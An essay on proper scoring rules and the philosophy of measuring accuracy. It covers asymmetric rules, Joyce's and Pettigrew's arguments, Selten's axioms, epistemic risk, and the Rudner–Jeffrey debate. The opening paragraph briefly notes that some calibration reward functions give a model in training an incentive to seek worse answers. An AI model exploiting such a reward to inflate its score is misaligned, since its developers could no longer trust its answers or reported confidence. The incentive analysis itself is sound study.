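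The hybrid in the last column comes from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Its reward is q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Apart from the sign and a constant, this is the asymmetric rule that Elliott and colleagues derived from the penalty 1 − q. Its threshold weight, 1/(1 − t), is concentrated on high thresholds, which suits a developer who is mainly worried about confident mistakes. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence gets −3.6, compared with −0.98 under the Brier version. The expected reward still rises with the chance of being right, so a model gains nothing by giving a worse answer. For answers that are unlikely to be right, however, the hybrid gives only about half the Brier version's reward for improvement. The log-loss version gives a model an incentive to look for bad answers, but these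 calculations only concern incentives, and a model in training may not find every strategy that would increase its reward.

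## Whether a measure of accuracy should carry practical preferences

Choosing a scoring rule to reflect which errors matter more to someone makes sense for paying forecasters or fitting models, but it seems stranger for measuring how accurate a belief was. If two people each gave a flood a 30% chance and the river then flooded, they seem equally wrong, even if one lives on the riverbank and the other on a hill. Many philosophers therefore want a measure of accuracy that does not depend on the practical consequences of errors.

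### The argument for neutrality

The argument has three premises:

1. The accuracy of a belief is its closeness to the truth.
2. How close a belief is to the truth doesn't depend on what anybody uses it for.
3. The costs of misses and false alarms do depend on what people use the belief for.

It follows that a measure of accuracy shouldn't reflect those costs.

The second and third premises are hard to deny, but the first, about closeness, implies less than it seems to. If the river floods, a belief of 0.8 was closer to the truth than a belief of 0.7, and the Brier score, log loss and the asymmetric beta rule all score it as more accurate. They differ in whether they penalize a belief of 0.1 in a flood that happens as much as a belief of 0.9 in one that doesn't. A symmetric rule requires the further premise that equal numerical distances from the truth are equally inaccurate.

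James Joyce included such a premise in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), which aimed to show, without appealing to bets, that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. He proved that, under any measure of inaccuracy that meets certain conditions, for any beliefs that break those laws there are alternative beliefs that obey them and are more accurate whatever happens. One condition, Normality, makes inaccuracy depend only on the numerical distance between each belief and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. This condition excludes asymmetry. The two flood beliefs are both 0.9 from the truth, so they must get the same penalty, whereas the beta rule, on the scale used earlier, gives them 1.97 and 1.00.

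A scoring rule based on numerical distance isn't necessarily proper. Levinstein imagines drawing a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball comes out, someone who gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a total absolute error of 4/3, while someone who gives each colour 0 has a lower total of 1, even though those probabilities don't add up to 1.

Joyce excluded the absolute error by also requiring that if two sets of beliefs are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them must be more accurate than either. He argued that if a change in belief doesn't improve accuracy, a second change of the same size in the same direction shouldn't either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Patrick Maher pointed out in 2002 that this argument supports only a weaker condition,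 that the halfway set is no *less* accurate. The absolute error satisfies the weaker condition, and Maher proved that Joyce's theorem fails without the stronger one.

Richard Pettigrew has tried several other approaches. In 2010, he and Hannes Leitgeb required inaccuracy to increase with the straight-line distance between a person's beliefs and the truth. Together with their other conditions, this leaves only the Brier score. Pettigrew concedes in his encyclopedia entry that they gave no reason for choosing straight-line distance. The sum of the absolute differences is also a standard measure of distance, and using it instead would have left only the absolute error.

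His later version, with Robert Williams, starts from Frank Ramsey's thought that someone who must hold the same degree of belief about every yellow toadstool does best to match the proportion that are unwholesome. Williams and Pettigrew turn this into a requirement on measures of inaccuracy. If a person must give the same degree of belief to every proposition in a set, the most accurate choice must be the share of them that are true. If the measure must also be continuous and total inaccuracy must be a sum over propositions, the rules that qualify are exactly the continuous, additive, strictly proper ones.

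Asymmetric rules pass this test. If two propositions out of three are true, the shared belief q should minimise 2S(q, 1) + S(q, 0). For every strictly proper rule, the minimum is at q = 2/3. But question weights fail the test. If one of two propositions is true and it has ten times the weight of the false one, the best shared belief is 10/11 instead of 1/2. This is an odd result for a theory of neutral accuracy, since fixed question weights never give anyone a reason to be dishonest.

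The asymmetry disappears again if the measure scores both "flood" and "no flood" and applies the same rule to every proposition, as philosophers usually assume. A threshold of t for one proposition is a threshold of 1 − t for its opposite, so the total weight is w(t) + w(1 − t), which is symmetric. The decision to treat all propositions alike removes the preference.

### Selten's four axioms

Selten reached the Brier score from another direction. Selten wanted to compare the success of rival theories that predict probabilities for the results of experiments. He proved that, up to rescaling, only the quadratic rule has these four properties:

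- Symmetry: renumbering the outcomes changes no score.
- Elongational invariance: adding an outcome to which the theory gives probability 0 changes no score.
- Incentive compatibility: the true probabilities, and only those, get the best expected score.
- Neutrality: if one of two theories is right, the expected loss from using the wrong one is the same whichever of them is right.

For a yes-or-no event, symmetry directly forbids treating misses and false alarms differently, but it still allows log loss. Neutrality excludes log loss too. These are the excess expected penalties for confusing 0.1 with 0.3 in each direction:

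| Rule | Believe 0.1, report 0.3 | Believe 0.3, report 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Log loss | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| Beta rule, α = 1, β = 3 | 0.142 | 0.167 |

The threshold weight w(t) shows why the Brier score is the only proper score that satisfies neutrality. If p is less than q, reporting q when the true probability is p has an expected excess loss of ∫ (t − p) w(t) dt, and the reverse mistake has ∫ (q − t) w(t) dt, both taken from p to q. The two are equal only if the average threshold between p and q, weighted by w, is exactly halfway. For that to hold for every pair, however close together, w must be constant, as it is for the Brier score. With two outcomes, neutrality and propriety are therefore enough to single out the Brier score without the symmetry axiom.

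Neutrality is attractive when judging between two theories, because a rule that penalises one error more than its reverse could favour one theory. It is harder to justify for the flood agency, whose threshold is 0.05 and whose stakes are 20. If the true chance of a flood is 0.10 and the agency is told 0.02, it leaves the town in place, and its expected loss is 1 higher than if it had evacuated. If the true chance is 0.02 and the agency is told 0.10, it evacuates, and its expected loss is only 0.6 higher than if it had left the town in place. Selten's axiom is a condition of fairness between theories, and it doesn't follow from the requirement that a score measure closeness to the truth.

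### Does caring about truth even require propriety?

In *Rational Credence and the Value of Truth* (2007), Allan Gibbard argued that someone could care purely about truth, wanting high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods, without valuing her beliefs according to a proper scoring rule. Absolute error, for example, fits that concern but is not proper. Gibbard thought propriety made more sense for a person who values her beliefs as a guide to action.

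Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, develop a similar doubt using two penalties, the error to the power 1.5 and the error cubed. Both give the best score to certainty in a truth and the worst to certainty in a falsehood, and both improve with every step towards the truth. But neither is proper, as the earlier table of powers showed. If somebody knows that the chance of an event is 0.7, the belief with the best expected score is about 0.85 under the first and 0.60 under the second. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard call the first rule liberal and the second conservative. They compare the rules to ways of marking exams, which all reward accuracy but treat risk differently. A medical school might deduct points for wrong answers to discourage guessing, while another school might not.

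It therefore seems that philosophers who hold that only accuracy has value in itself must either accept improper rules as legitimate or concede that something besides accuracy matters.

The best reply relies on what David Lewis called immodesty, the idea that a rational person shouldn't expect another set of beliefs to be more accurate than her own, since she would then have reason to switch. A credence of 0.7 is rational for someone who knows that the chance is 0.7, so a measure that makes her expect 0.85 to be more accurate must be wrong. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard answer that this argument defends propriety by valuing coherence or self-trust, which are different from accuracy.

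Their answer seems right as a criticism of the theory that accuracy is all that matters. But it does little to weaken the case for grading forecasts with a proper rule, because the grader wants one for a different reason, to find out what the forecaster believes.

Immodesty also fails to support neutrality, because every strictly proper rule satisfies it, however lopsided its weight. Joyce's revised argument from 2009 doesn't support neutrality either. He reasoned that any beliefs that obey the laws of probability could match the objective chances, and that someone who learned that they did would have to adopt them. He concluded that no legitimate measure should make an alternative to such beliefs at least as accurate in every case and more accurate in some. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, found a gap in the first step. Someone could be certain that the chance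 of rain is 1 and also certain that it won't rain. Her beliefs obey the laws of probability, but nobody could rationally arrive at them by learning the chances. Even if Joyce could close that gap, his condition would admit the beta rule along with the Brier score.

### Letting expected decisions choose the rule

Infinitely many rules are strictly proper, and Levinstein thinks that accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one over another. He instead assumes that all value is ultimately practical. By Schervish's theorem, a person who averages her losses over the decisions she might face gets a proper rule. The rule is specific to her but isn't tied to any particular decision, so she can use it before she knows what her beliefs will be for.

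In his example, Alice, a baseball fan, gives her team a 50% chance of winning. She can look up who is pitching, which would change her estimate to 75% or 25%. Or she can take a gamble with a 20% chance of learning the result for certain and an 80% chance of learning nothing. Looking up the pitcher gives her an expected Brier penalty of 0.1875, against 0.2 for the gamble. Under log loss the order reverses, with 0.56 for the pitcher and 0.55 for the gamble. Wanting only to be accurate therefore doesn't tell Alice which option to take, and she also needs to choose a scoring rule.

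Some comparisons of accuracy don't depend on which proper scoring rule is used. For example, Alice should prefer an election poll of 5,000 people to an equally well-run poll of 50, whatever decisions she expects to make. Such comparisons are neutral between practical preferences, but they leave many pairs of beliefs unranked.

An account based on guessing might seem to avoid practical costs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits it to Gabrielle Kerbel, who built on a suggestion by Sophie Horowitz. Suppose a person must guess either that the river will flood or that a biased coin will land heads, and she gets one point if she is right. If her belief in a flood is q and the coin's known chance of heads is x, she picks the flood when q is greater than x. With every x from 0 to 1 equally likely, her expected score is

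1 − (1 − q)²/2 if the river floods

(1 − q²)/2 if it does not.

This is half the Brier score with the sign reversed, apart from an amount that depends only on the outcome. It involves no practical decisions and so no practical costs, but it still depends on the mix of coins. If coins with a low chance of heads were more common, the rule would put more weight on low thresholds, because the distribution of x has the same role as w(t). Spreading the coins evenly is therefore also a choice, equivalent to weighting all decision thresholds equally, as the Brier score does.

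Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object to basing accuracy on practical consequences because inaccurate beliefs are sometimes useful and accurate ones sometimes useless or harmful. For example, a traveller who gets the departure time wrong might miss a train that later crashes. Levinstein can reply that he counts only the losses from decisions that depend on the belief, averaged before anyone knows which decision will arise, so a lucky escape doesn't make the belief score well. But he has to accept that some accurate beliefs are useless. His measure gives almost no weight to a belief about whether the Sahara has an odd number of grains of sand, because hardly anyone will ever bet on it.

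That consequence suggests that he has measured what accuracy is worth to a person, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. The riverbank dweller and the hill dweller were equally far from the truth, but the error mattered more to one of them. Somebody designing a scoring rule usually needs to measure what accuracy is worth.

### When some truths matter more than others

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2019), in *Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning*, argue that a measure of accuracy can't be neutral once it covers two questions. Suppose Alison doubts that most chemical elements are metals but strongly believes that President Taft wore a handlebar moustache, and Bill has the opposite opinions. If both claims are true, it isn't clear who is more accurate. Giving each person a single score requires weighing chemistry against Taft's moustache, and weighting them equally is also a judgement about their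 importance. They compare this to asking how far Berlin is from Paris and London. The natural answer is two distances, unless someone, such as a travelling salesperson, has a reason to add them.

A person with practical aims can supply the weights, but someone who wants only accuracy can't, they argue, and so has no right to a numerical measure. They also doubt that other intellectual aims, such as explanation, could supply the weights. A physicist might care ten times as much about a fundamental theory as about the number of blades of grass in Hyde Park because the theory explains more, but it is unclear whether particle physics explains more than the theory of spacetime does.

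Joyce responds by relying only on conclusions that hold under every reasonable measure of accuracy. Pettigrew, in a passage that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler quote, lets each person adopt any continuous, additive, strictly proper measure as her own. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler reply that accuracy then depends on personal interests, which is what defenders of accuracy set out to avoid. Joyce's response seems better, although it settles only some comparisons. It doesn't settle whether Alison or Bill did better, but perhaps that question doesn't need an answer. A forecasting site that has no view about which subjects matter more can publish a separate score for each subject.

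Fixed question weights also can't meet Levinstein's objection, from the debate about closeness to the truth, that importance can depend on what else is true. Suppose a physicist thinks a theory has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, a certain particle has an 80% chance of decaying quickly, and otherwise a 20% chance, so her overall probability of quick decay is 0.5. Now suppose the fact about the particle matters ten times as much if the theory is right. The belief that minimises her expected penalty is

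(10 × 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.5 × 0.2)/(10 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.75.

The varying importance works as an outcome weight, because the fact is more likely to matter if the particle decays quickly. She could avoid this by fixing the weight at its present expected value, 5.5, but then the measure would no longer reflect how much the fact matters. If the decay had nothing to do with the theory, 0.5 would remain the best belief.

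### Attitudes to epistemic risk

Some errors can also matter more than others for reasons that aren't practical. William James observed in 1897 that seeking truth and avoiding error are different aims. Someone who believes very little makes few mistakes but misses many truths.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple model of this for beliefs that a person either holds or doesn't. Let a true belief be worth R, a false one −W, and no belief 0. Believing a proposition with probability p is worthwhile if p exceeds W/(R + W). Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.65. A person with R = 2 and W = 3 has a threshold of 0.6, so she believes the proposition. A person with R = 1 and W = 2 has a threshold of about 0.67, so she suspends judgement. They agree about the probability, and neither is considering practical consequences, but they weigh error against truth differently.

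Boris Babic extends this idea to degrees of belief in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk* (2019). He treats the riskiness of a belief as a sign of how sensitive a person is to one type of error compared with another, and shows that risk is a rescaled mirror image of expected inaccuracy. The least risky belief is at the peak of the curve H(p), where the penalty is the same for either outcome. That belief is 0.5 for the Brier score and log loss, and about 0.37 for the asymmetric beta rule.

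Before seeing any evidence, a person who uses the beta rule and wants to take as little risk as possible would therefore start at 0.37. If she started at 0.5, she would lose 0.69 if the event didn't happen and only 0.19 if it did, even though the rule's largest penalty for a miss is three times its largest penalty for a false alarm.

Blackwell and Drucker also treat attitudes to risk as part of how a person values truth, but they conclude, more radically, that rationality requires only that her beliefs fit her own way of valuing it. If the two don't fit, she can change either. They therefore reject the demand that everybody's beliefs be judged by a proper rule. A forecasting site could build Babic's asymmetry into its threshold weight and still get honest reports, which it wouldn't get from an improper rule.

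Removing every practical cost from a measure of accuracy doesn't make it symmetric, so anyone who wants a symmetric measure has to give a reason other than neutrality.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on the scientist's job

The same dispute arises in practice over whether an expert should consider the harm a mistake could do when she decides what to tell other people. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that she must. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought a claim that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient needs much more evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

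Richard Jeffrey argued in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He pointed out that people might use the same vaccine on children or on animals. The harm from wrongly calling it safe would be very different in the two cases, so they require different amounts of evidence.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.9, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it.

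Jeffrey's view is stronger when a forecast has several users. In the coastal town, the fisherman has a threshold of 0.25 and the restaurant owner one of 0.75. With stakes of 1 each and a 0.5 chance of a storm, both prepare if the forecaster announces only "storm". The fisherman then expects to lose 0.125, the least he can, but the restaurant owner expects to lose 0.375, when not preparing would reduce that to 0.125. If the forecaster announces "no storm", neither prepares, and the two expected losses are reversed. If the forecaster reports 0.5, only the fisherman prepares, and each expects to lose 0.125. Raising the forecast to 0.8 for the fisherman's sake would make the restaurant owner prepare too, and her expected loss would again be 0.375.

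Rudner's scientist does no harm when there is a single known decision. The flood agency evacuates above 0.05, so a forecaster who knows this can say "evacuate" or "stay", and the agency expects to lose no more than it would with the exact probability. The problem arises only when the decision changes. If a new road makes evacuation easier, so that a miss is now as bad as 39 false alarms, the threshold falls to 0.025. The agency can't tell from yesterday's "stay" whether the chance was 0.04, which would now call for evacuation, or 0.01, which would not. Since the relative harm of the two errors changes more often than people expect, it seems wise to ask for the probability even when there is only one user.

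Rudner's point is stronger when applied to the work before the report. A forecaster has to decide how long to look for evidence and which details to leave out of her model. When the model is too simple, the scoring rule used to fit it affects where its probabilities are wrong. She may also have to round her answer to "low", "medium" or "high", and wherever she puts the boundaries, they will suit some users' thresholds better than others'. All of these choices depend on how much different errors matter, even if she then reports exactly what she believes. The flood agency can tell her which errors matter most to it by putting extra weight on thresholds near 0.05 in the scoring rule.
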